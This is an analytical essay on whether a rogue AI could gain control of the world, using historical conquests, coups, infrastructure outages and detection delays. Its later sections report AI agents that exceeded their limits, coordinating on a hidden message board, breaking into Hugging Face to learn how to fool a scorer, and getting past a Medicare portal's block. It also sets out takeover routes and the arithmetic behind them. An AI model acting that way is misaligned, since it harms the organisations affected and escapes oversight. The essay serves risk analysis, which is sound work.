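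Disease probably also helped the Spaniards. In response to Kokotajlo's essay, Barnett objected that smallpox and other European diseases had devastated the American empires. Kokotajlo answered that an empire ten thousand times as large as its attackers would still be a thousand times as large after losing 90 per cent of its strength, and that disease gave the Portuguese no such help in the Indian Ocean. Barnett thought that a society that had lost nine tenths of its people would hardly work as a society. Barnett seems right on this point, since an army needs commanders and suppliers as well as numbers, but the deaths don't explain why the Tlaxcaltecs, who also caught the diseases, sided with Cortés.

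The other is luck, or at least selection. When someone at the talk asked whether any would-be conquistadors had failed, Kokotajlo said he thought that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that there had probably been failed attempts to conquer India. The three successes show that such a conquest is possible, but not how often to expect one.

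Carballo argues that the Tlaxcaltecs helped the Spanish, who would end up ruling them, because they misunderstood what they were agreeing to. In the politics they knew, a dominant city taxed its subjects and mostly left them to run their own government, religion and trade, but Spain was starting to impose direct rule. The Tlaxcaltecs kept some self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, but this wasn't the bargain they had expected. A government that dealt with a rogue AI could make the same mistake, perhaps by assuming that the AI only wanted money or protection. It would know how Cortés's alliances turned out, but it might still make a deal if a neighbouring enemy seemed much more dangerous than the AI.

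### The bankers of Bengal

In 1757, some of the people in Bengal who might have resisted the East India Company sought its help instead. The Company was an English trading company with its own soldiers, and one of several powers competing for influence as the Mughal empire fell apart. Far Outliers' *Bengalis Recruit the East India Company, 1757* (2020) reproduces a passage about this from the historian William Dalrymple. The bankers and merchants who had supported the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daula, turned against him, joined discontented officers in his army, and sought the Company's troops to help remove him. Dalrymple calls this quite new in Indian history and says it wasn't part of an imperial master plan.

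Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's force, had about 3,000 men, 2,100 of them Indian infantry. According to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey*, Siraj had around 50,000 men and 50 cannon, while Clive had ten cannon and two small howitzers. But the Jagat Seths, a banking family who feared that Siraj would seize their fortune, had joined Clive in secretly offering the throne to one of Siraj's commanders, Mir Jafar. Mir Jafar led the cavalry, and on the day of the battle he refused to take part.

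Betrayal alone can't account for the result. If all 16,000 of the cavalry stood aside, Siraj still had 34,000 men, more than eleven for every one of Clive's. Siraj's gunners hadn't covered their gunpowder, so a rainstorm soaked it. Clive's gunners had covered theirs, but Siraj's men advanced in the belief that the Company's guns were useless too. The Company also had better-drilled infantry. Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* traces this advantage to 1746, when 700 Indian soldiers whom the French had trained to fire in ranks defeated the army of a local ruler's son within minutes, near what is now Chennai. At Plassey, low participation, better methods and luck multiplied one another's effects.

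The Company's next steps matter more for the question of lasting control. Mir Jafar became ruler in name only and had to sign away most of his power. In 1765 the Company got the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it used the money to buy goods and pay troops. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of 250,000, and the vast majority of its soldiers were Indian, according to the National Army Museum. The Company had used soldiers and money from India to become stronger than its Indian opponents.

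The East India Company wasn't really a small actor, since Parliament backed it with ships and soldiers, and a rogue AI would have no such backing. The Company's takeover was also slow. Still, the bankers' reasoning applies worryingly well to AI. They hired a capable outsider to deal with a domestic enemy, and didn't think they were joining a foreign conquest. A government, a company or a faction in a civil war might turn to a very capable AI system for the same reason, without thinking it was siding with the AI against humanity. The war would look like an ordinary one between two groups of people, one with better advisers. If those advisers were a rogue AI, the winners might find afterwards that the AI was in control.

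### Whose side the other AI systems take

Much of the defenders' strength will consist of AI systems, so it matters greatly whether those systems would help a rogue AI, fight it or keep doing what their owners asked. Alice, the escaped AI in the earlier example, became a serious opponent only when other copies joined it and brought their machines.

Yudkowsky expects AI systems to cooperate with one another. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he argued that playing different AIs off against one another stops working once they can reason about each other's code. People find it hard to trust one another partly because they can't read each other's minds. Two programs could in principle inspect each other, check that each would keep its side of a deal, and so make agreements that people can't. Copies of one model might not even need to inspect each other, because each could reason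 that another copy with the same information would make the same decision, so that if it cooperated, the other would too.

Barnett denies that all the important AIs will be copies, because several companies will train their own models, and even one company's models will differ once it has adapted them to particular jobs. He also doubts that copies would automatically act as one. Each copy might want resources for itself, just as identical twins keep separate bank accounts, and then the copies would want different things. He thinks clever reasoning about each other's decisions doesn't address the main difficulty of cooperation, which is getting many parties to communicate and synchronise their efforts without waste. In his view, this difficulty is why very large organisations become clumsy.

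Barnett's prediction that people will see the danger coming depends on AIs getting better at cooperating gradually. He says that today's systems can't merge, meaning that two AIs with different aims can't become one that pursues a mixture of both. A reader pointed out that engineers already merge models by combining their weights, but that doesn't produce a compromise between two agents' aims. Another asked why the limits of today's models should be evidence about future agents. Barnett's stronger point, which doesn't depend on today's models, is that power would become concentrated no faster than AIs' ability to cooperate improved, so people could pull back when the downsides became clear. He thinks that people will hand important decisions to AIs while the AIs cooperate only somewhat better than people do, and that later, smarter generations can deal with whatever comes next.

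This last step is the weakest, because a problem that people pass on may have no solution by the time somebody smarter receives it. Readers also doubted that people would pull back. One gave the example of climate change, which people have seen coming for decades and have found expensive and divisive to address. The example is apt because climate change is a collective-action problem, and getting competing companies to agree to stop making their AIs better at working together would be one too.

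Other readers thought AIs wouldn't need to merge to be dangerous. AIs that expected their makers to replace them soon, and that had a lot of practical power but no legal rights, would share an interest in changing this before newer models arrived. Barnett took this more seriously than the arguments about copies, and suggested giving AIs legal rights so they would have less reason to band together.

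Erdil doubted that "all AIs" would act as a group any more than young people do. Patel agreed that people misuse arguments about whole classes, as Marxists do when they ask why a class doesn't rise up, but he thought AIs were an exception because they are copies. Erdil then gave what he considered probably the biggest reason for doubt, which is that current AIs don't seem to want anything of the kind. When Patel brought up research in which OpenAI's models wrote out plans to cheat on coding problems, Erdil compared them to pupils given a test with the answers printed on the back. That is a reasonable defence of the models' motives, but it is less reassuring about their reliability as defenders, since a guard who takes any available shortcut does the job badly.

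Experiments on how AI agents cooperate don't clearly favour either side. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents were told to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. AIs can therefore cooperate at other people's expense without anybody planning it. But in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a game in which each player could contribute to a common pool or keep its money and share in what the others had paid. Some ordinary language models kept up high contributions, while models trained to reason at length often did badly, so a conspiracy of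 AIs may also face Olson's problem. Both experiments were low-stakes games in which cooperating broke no rule. A real case is more worrying, although not all the agents took part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

A tendency for copies to act together would also help the defenders if the copies were loyal. A hundred governments might leave the work to one another, but ten million copies of a model that reliably does what its owner wants wouldn't, and they could immediately share what they learned about an attacker. Which side the AIs take therefore depends mostly on whether their makers can train them to be reliable. Reliable AIs would raise participation in the defense, but if the training fails, the failure is likely to show up in every copy of the model.

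### Whether one AI comes to dominate

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner think that a world that starts with many AIs may not stay that way. Nobody can copy a brain, so a human organisation that wants to do more thinking has to hire more people, who have their own interests. An AI's owner, or the AI itself, can copy the program perfectly at almost no cost and run it on all available hardware. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect decisions to become centralised. If several very capable AIs exist at the same time, the better ones get more computing power and use it to improve themselves, the differences grow, and eventually one may dominate the others.

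This argument appears as a reason for concern in the paper's opening discussion, before the formal model, which compares how much human welfare different futures would produce. The argument is right about copying, but its weak point is the phrase "all the hardware there is". A program that costs nothing to copy still needs chips, and the owners of the chips have competing products to run on them. An AI slightly better than its rivals would get more customers, but Google wouldn't hand over its data centres to a competitor's model for that reason. The argument therefore makes a better case for a few very large groups of copies than for a single one.

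Like the writers on gradual disempowerment, Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push companies into leaving decisions to AIs. This is Olson's problem again, because each company gets the savings while everybody shares the risk. They add that a lasting balance between several powerful AIs would also be bad for people, who would have little influence on any of them. Patel makes a similar point about the Spaniards, who conquered Mexico while fighting among themselves. Competition among AIs would make it harder for any one of them to rule, but it wouldn't necessarily protect anybody else.

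### When only a tenth take part

Suppose the rest of the world uses only a tenth of its resources against a rogue AI, so that a is 0.1, and that the AI is no more effective than its opponents and has disabled nothing. The AI would then match its opponents with a share of 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent it would need if everyone else used all their resources against it. Being ten times as effective as its opponents would lower the required share by the same amount.

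Recruiting allies would help the AI more than others' indifference would. If a tenth of the rest of the world's resources fought against the AI, another tenth fought for it, and the other eight tenths stayed out, the AI's side would be slightly stronger, however little the AI itself owned. But the AI would then depend on its allies, who could leave.

A tenth would be four times what governments spend on their armed forces in peacetime, so it isn't an absurdly low figure. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent roughly 40 per cent of its output on the war. If the whole world did that, the AI would need about 29 per cent.

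## Single points of failure

Countries and companies that want to fight a rogue AI can use only the resources that still work. The rest make up the disabled share, d, in the strength ratio.

Pessimists use d to reply precisely to the economists. The defenders' total is misleading if much of it depends on a few shared components, because whoever stops or captures those components doesn't need to match the rest.

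A rogue AI gains more by capturing a component than by disabling it. If the AI can use whatever depends on the component, it gains those resources and its opponents lose them, as when it recruits an ally. Whether the AI captures or disables components, the reply works only if a very large part of the world depends on very few of them.

### Where dependence is concentrated

Cloud computing, which means renting computers in somebody else's data centre, is the obvious place to look for single points of failure. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. These three are also among the five companies that own about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

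Chip production depends heavily on a few companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Taiwan as central to making AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, earned about 70 per cent of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in 2025, according to TrendForce. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. If every chip factory closed, installed chips would keep running, and the defenders would feel the loss later, when they wanted to replace or add to them. Chip production therefore matters more in a long struggle than at its start.

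The leading AI models also come from few companies. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that these three companies received nearly 90 per cent of what businesses paid for access to language models.

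These figures measure sales, not dependence. Amazon divides its data centres into dozens of separate regions, and a fault in one usually leaves the others running. Customers can sometimes move to another region or supplier, and armies keep much of their equipment off the commercial cloud. But a product with a tiny market share can still stop many organisations when it fails, as one did in 2024.

### Two accidents

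CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on the computers of many large organisations. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty update that made Windows machines crash and fail to restart. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then the update had stopped 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all computers running Windows.

The effects were out of proportion to that number, because the machines belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Engineers had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time. Six days after the fault, CrowdStrike said that more than 97 per cent of its customers' Windows machines were working again.

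However, the loss was small relative to the world economy. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct cost to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Those companies take in nearly $19 trillion a year, so the loss equaled two or three hours of their revenue.

The second accident happened at Amazon on 20 October 2025. A fault in northern Virginia prevented other programs from finding one of Amazon's databases, which many of Amazon's own services needed to work. Amazon restored the database within about three hours, but the failures that followed took longer to clear, and the outage lasted about 15 hours in total. It interrupted banking, messaging and games. Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received more than 17 million reports about some 3,500 companies in over 60 countries.

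Both accidents support the pessimists' point that a single mistake by one company can stop thousands of organisations in many countries at once, and the owners of those organisations may not know beforehand that they depend on that company. But almost everything was working again within hours or days, which supports the economists.

Recovery from an attack would probably be harder than recovery from these accidents, though. The engineers at CrowdStrike and Amazon found the causes quickly, they had electricity and telephones, and nobody was trying to stop them. A hostile AI could choose the moment, cause several failures at once and interfere with the repairs. Some things also take far longer to replace than software, such as an advanced chip factory, which takes years to build.

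The CrowdStrike fault mostly missed China, because few organisations there buy the company's software. China also has its own large cloud companies and AI developers. Rivalry between states lowers participation in a joint response to a rogue AI, but it also gives them separate systems, which limits how much one failure can disable. Pessimists who assume both a divided world and a single weak point have to explain how the two fit together. The weak point could be something that rivals share, such as Taiwan's chip factories.

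### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Using several AI models seems to give defenders some protection, since an attacker who fools one model still has to fool the others. How much protection depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

The largest test of whether language models make the same mistakes is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly longer lists of options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent at random.

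More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. With accuracy held constant, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. A bank that replaced one of its two AI suppliers to get a more independent second opinion would therefore gain rather little on this measure.

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors because a hard question often has one tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. For each pair among 38 models, they measured how often the other models gave the same wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the pair's agreement beyond that rate. Pairs still shared more errors than this baseline predicted.

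They also found a way to tell which pairs share fewer. They ran the models' writing through a compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models' texts shrink a lot when compressed together, the models probably produce text in similar ways. Excess agreement, where zero is chance, was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, among the least similar. This is a correlation across one group of models, and nobody has yet shown that choosing suppliers by this measure makes a real system safer.

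Taking a vote among many models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Defenders looking for a rogue AI might do better to investigate every alarm that any model raised than to wait for most models to agree, though many of those alarms would be false.

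Two models that make the same mistakes on exam questions about Colombian law could make quite different ones when guarding a network against an intruder. But models also tend to err together in forecasting, which is closer to the judgement a defender needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose answers were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, so the exact figures are doubtful.

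AI guards could be much less effective together if they tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose that each of three guards misses one attack in five. If their misses are independent, all three miss only one attack in 125. If they always miss the same attacks, the second and third guards add nothing. Real models are somewhere between these cases, so Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems amount to fewer than three independent obstacles to a rogue AI.

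### How a small group takes a state

In politics the best-known single point of failure is a chain of command. The people who carry out a coup take the few positions from which orders come, without outproducing their country or defeating its army in the field. The rest of the state mostly carries on under the new leaders.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military, or by other elites within the state, to unseat the sitting executive. They started with 14 earlier lists, checked the events against news reports, and removed rebellions, popular protests, foreign invasions and rumours. This left 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, or 49.7 per cent, succeeded. They counted an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days, so the successes include many who didn't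 stay in power for long.

A success rate of one half is remarkable for groups so small. In Arreguin-Toft's lopsided wars, the weak side won 28.5 per cent of the time. But plotters choose their moment, and most who expect to fail never start, so the even odds apply only to coups that somebody thought worth trying. Such attempts are rare. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a more recent analysis, counts 491 since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one attempt per country every 25 years. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies that never reached an attempt between 1945 and 2023.

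The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why such small forces can win. *Seizing Power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. An officer who hears that a coup has begun can't easily tell whether it will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is "supremely dangerous", as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* puts it. So the officers all try to guess what the others will do.

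In a hypothetical country, coup plotters control one of ten equally strong army units. If the other nine commanders all expect the government to survive, they defend it, and the plotters lose, outnumbered nine to one. If they all expect the coup to succeed, they stay in barracks or join it, and the plotters win, although they began with only a tenth of the army. The starting forces are the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on what the commanders expect. If only one of the other nine units fights, it and the plotters' unit are equally strong.

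This is why plotters hurry to a broadcasting station. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters usually announce they are in control before they are, to create "self-fulfilling expectations". If commanders believe the announcement, they support the plotters, who then gain the control they claimed. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters failed to shut down the channel CNN Türk in time, and President Erdoğan appeared on it.

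On Singh's account, tanks and economic output alone don't decide who wins a coup. An AI that was good at persuasion, or that controlled what officers heard, might tip one with very few resources of its own. But Powell and Thyne's plotters were already inside the state, with troops, rank and colleagues who recognised their voices. Officers are unlikely to obey a stranger who phones their base and claims to be in charge of the country, so a rogue AI would first need a position inside the institutions it meant to take.

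### Coups with fewer people

Governments may themselves make AI systems a single point of failure. Forethought argues that advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. The paper is about human plotters and describes three ways AI could help them.

Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Today even a dictator needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse an illegal order. A company's executives could also build systems that are secretly loyal to them and would serve the army that bought them only until they received different instructions. And a few people could keep the best AI for strategy, persuasion or weapons design to themselves, leaving anyone who might check their power with weaker tools.

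Each of these removes part of the difficulty Singh describes. Nobody has to win over nine commanders if one person controls the software that runs nine tenths of the force. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those could keep other forces from intervening, so the danger could be serious even if an army were only partly automated. It also warns that if one AI developer designed most of a country's military systems, those systems might well share the same flaws.

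No army has machines like these yet, and Forethought says all three dangers depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. Armies also test what they buy, more carefully when the supplier might be disloyal. But their rivals' progress could push them to buy in a hurry, which Forethought expects in a crisis.

The paper is relevant to rogue AI because an army that can't detect its AI systems' loyalty to a company's chief executive probably can't detect their loyalty to their own aims either. Forethought considers a mixed case in which human plotters use AI systems that only pretend to be on their side. The coup succeeds, and the AI systems later take power from the plotters.

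### One state and the other governments

The world has nearly 200 governments, most with their own armed forces, and none of those forces takes orders from another country's capital unless it has agreed to. Capturing one country's chain of command therefore doesn't give control of its neighbours' forces. In late 2025, soldiers tried to seize power in Benin and failed after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, as ADF Magazine reports. Outsiders can't be relied on to stop a takeover, since allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts eleven successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020 and five failures. But a captured state's neighbours still have working governments that can decide whether to intervene.

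The number 200 somewhat overstates the defenders' advantage, because power is spread so unevenly among them. If a rogue AI captured the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, and could use all of the country's resources, everyone else would still have three times as much. If half of the others' resources were also out of action and only half of the rest went into the fight, the AI would be ahead by four to three. Forethought thinks that a coup in whichever country leads in AI could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world.

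That calculation favors the AI, because seizing a government wouldn't by itself give it the country's farms, factories and people, and some of the country's soldiers and engineers would work against the new rulers. The AI would also have to capture the state without alarming other governments. After one government fell to an AI, the rest would check their own systems, and those that had bought from the same supplier would check first.

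### What the rogue AI itself depends on

The strength ratio leaves out damage to the rogue AI's own side, which it should include. If the AI shut down the cloud companies' machines, it would also shut down any of its own copies running on them. The more of the world's infrastructure it disabled, the fewer places it would have left to run, unless it had prepared some of its own.

Defenders can use this too. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a large AI project is relatively easy to disable, and that states will threaten to do so if a rival looks close to dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument is about states, but a rogue AI with most of its computing power in a few large sites would be vulnerable in the same way. If it spread itself across thousands of small machines, it would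 be much harder to stop, but it would be slower and less able to run many copies that work closely together.

Quietly capturing a cloud company would avoid some of this trouble, because the machines would keep running. But the AI would then depend on the company's staff, power suppliers and customers either not noticing or being unable to do anything about it.

### The case for many AI providers

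If dependence on a few AI companies is dangerous, governments could try to keep several in business and buy from more than one. Forethought recommends this especially for military systems, along with rules that prevent any one person from directing enough of them to stage a coup. It also recommends against merging AI development into a single national project unless other dangers require it. The aim is to ensure that any developer or model with a secret plan would control only part of the force.

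Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that some dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, call for tighter control over who has the best models. Others, such as a small group gaining power over everyone else, call for making those models more widely available. He worries about measures that reduce competition among providers or reserve advanced AI for a chosen few, and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. He also wants courts, legislatures and the press to have strong AI so that they can keep watch on governments that use it. OpenAI would lose business under the restrictions he opposes, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

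The findings about shared errors weaken the case for using several suppliers but don't defeat it. Having three suppliers is a poor defence against a trick that exploits a mistake all their models make. It is still a good defence against an outage at one company, or against a loyalty that one company's executives deliberately put in its model, because neither spreads to a competitor by itself. To protect against shared mistakes too, a government would have to measure how its suppliers' models fail, since models from different companies may fail in the same ways.

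Having more providers also means more models that might escape and more places to guard, since each provider trains and stores its own powerful models. Companies in close competition may also spend less time on safety. Shared systems can be quicker to repair, too. Barak suggests that if AI comes to protect many different computer systems, securing them may partly mean keeping one common layer of AI up to date. The arrangement that let CrowdStrike withdraw its faulty update for everyone in 78 minutes had also delivered it to 8.5 million machines.

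Competition among providers therefore reduces the largest loss that one failure can cause, but adds places where a smaller failure can start. The largest loss matters more for the economists' claim, because a rogue AI with a tiny share of the world's resources would have to disable nearly everything else. If it had 0.1 per cent and no other advantage, it would need to keep 99.9 per cent of the defenders' resources out of action just to match the rest.

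### Half the defenders out of action

Disabling half of the defenders' resources would lower the share that a rogue AI with no other advantage needs from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent. No accident has disabled anywhere near that much.

An AI with 40 per cent, or 40 units, would then be ahead, because only 30 of the defenders' 60 units would still work. It would lose that lead once the defenders had repaired a third of the damage, which would take less than a week if they worked as fast as CrowdStrike's customers did.

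## How quickly defenders notice and respond

CrowdStrike's engineers soon knew that something was wrong and that their own software had caused it, but defenders facing a rogue AI might take weeks to notice a problem or identify its cause.

A response has four steps: defenders notice that something is wrong, work out who or what is responsible, get a decision from people with the authority to act, and carry it out, for instance by cancelling stolen passwords, switching off a data centre or sending in soldiers. They can sometimes skip a step. A company can remove an intruder from its machines without knowing who it is, but the intruder can then try another company.

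In the strength ratio, participation stays close to zero until the defenders decide to act, and the rogue AI's share can grow in the meantime. How much the delay matters depends on how fast that share grows. A delay of two months could decide the outcome if the share doubled every week, but the share would not rise during any delay if the AI grew no faster than the world economy.

People who argued about how quickly defenders would notice and respond used to rely on analogies. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems several times without their makers' permission, and the dates are now public.

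### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents had already worked out the answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents were acting together against the wishes of the people in charge of them, though not to take over anything, and two well-equipped companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face, had to notice what they were doing.

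Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, relying heavily on AI tools that they say were often unreliable. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

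The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Forlini's reconstruction in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
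| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to the agents' activity, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage that the agents had caused, OpenAI's security team opened an investigation and wiped the message board as a side effect of its repairs |
| 8 July | The agents built a new message board |
| 9–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
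| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to discover what its agents had been doing |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm, and staff removed the intruder and reported the attack to the police. They didn't know whose agents these were or which model the agents ran on. OpenAI found out almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

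Nobody knew who was responsible until eleven days after the attack began. OpenAI had first seen the behaviour about eight weeks before it discovered its full extent. The people handling the July outage didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

The delay in identifying the attacker could also have led governments that already distrusted each other to act against the wrong target first. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). For five days after Hugging Face's announcement, nobody outside the two companies could rule out a Chinese model.

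### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. An Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system, blocked its access to some information. The agent got in anyway and read files that weren't public, and neither the Australian government nor OpenAI noticed.

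OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review its records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next through emails tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security problems. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

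OpenAI took 55 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell anyone, so the Australian government received no message for twelve weeks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

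OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But detection was worse than in the Hugging Face case, where the victim caught the intruder within days. This time the victim never noticed, and OpenAI found the intrusion only by searching old records. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on that search and using about 7,000 chips, and that it has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

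*M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, put the median time that human intruders went undetected in the break-ins it investigated at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before but down from 416 in 2011. Part of the drop since 2011 comes from ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to demand payment. The median also excludes intruders nobody has found, and a rogue AI that wanted to grow quietly would try to avoid detection.

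### Seeing the danger and waiting

Noticing a danger doesn't guarantee a response. The reader who cited climate change in reply to Barnett also gave the example of COVID-19, whose harms were visible in January 2020.

Covid-19 was detected and identified quickly. The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and scientists published the virus's genome within two weeks. The organisation declared an international emergency on 30 January, but Britain did not order its population to stay at home until 23 March, 53 days later. In a November 2025 report, the UK's official Covid-19 inquiry called February 2020 a lost month. It relied on modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or nearly half. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved,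 but infections were doubling every few days, so a week mattered.

Deciding took longer than noticing and identifying together, because the remedy was expensive and most of the harm was still in the future. A rogue AI could pose the same problem. Switching off a large cloud company to stop a few suspicious programs would do immediate damage, and an official who did it needlessly would have to justify it. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a much smaller version of this choice on 27 June and let a test keep running, though they would have lost only the test by stopping it.

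Taiwan responded quickly to COVID-19, checking passengers from Wuhan from the day news of the outbreak broke. This supports the economists' view, since a world of many governments probably includes some that act quickly. But Taiwan's early start protected mostly Taiwan, and a rogue AI could keep growing in whichever country was slowest to look for it.

### Days and doublings

The table assumes that a rogue AI starts with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources. It applies the earlier doubling arithmetic to the delays from 2026, first with the AI's size relative to everyone else doubling every four months and then every week.

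| Delay | Share after it, doubling every four months | Share after it, doubling every week |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days (start of the Hugging Face attack to its announcement) | 0.10% | 0.2% |
| 11 days (start of the attack to OpenAI's discovery that it was responsible) | 0.11% | 0.3% |
| 14 days (Mandiant's median) | 0.11% | 0.4% |
| 55 days (Medicare access to OpenAI noticing) | 0.14% | 19% |
| 84 days (Medicare access to OpenAI's email) | 0.16% | 80% |

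If the AI doubles every four months, even the Medicare delay hardly matters. The AI's share would still be below 0.2 per cent, and even after a year it would be under 1 per cent. If the AI doubles every week, the same delay would give it time to take over. An AI with large advantages in a fight would need a smaller share, only 0.5 per cent in the most favourable case considered earlier. It would take nine months to reach that share if it doubled every four months, but only about 16 days if it doubled every week. If identifying the AI took 11 of those days, governments would have about five left to decide and act.

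Much therefore depends on whether anything could double every week. Factories almost certainly couldn't, since Forethought's author would bet against even monthly doubling soon after AGI. Programs can spread much faster across existing machines. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), David Moore and colleagues found that a self-copying program at first doubled the number of machines it infected every 8.5 seconds. It reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and ran out of new ones after infecting some 75,000.

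The number of agents on the OpenAI message board also grew quickly. More than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July, roughly doubling each day. But OpenAI had started all of these agents, so they could recruit only as many as OpenAI launched. Wijk and colleagues report that the numbers rose when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

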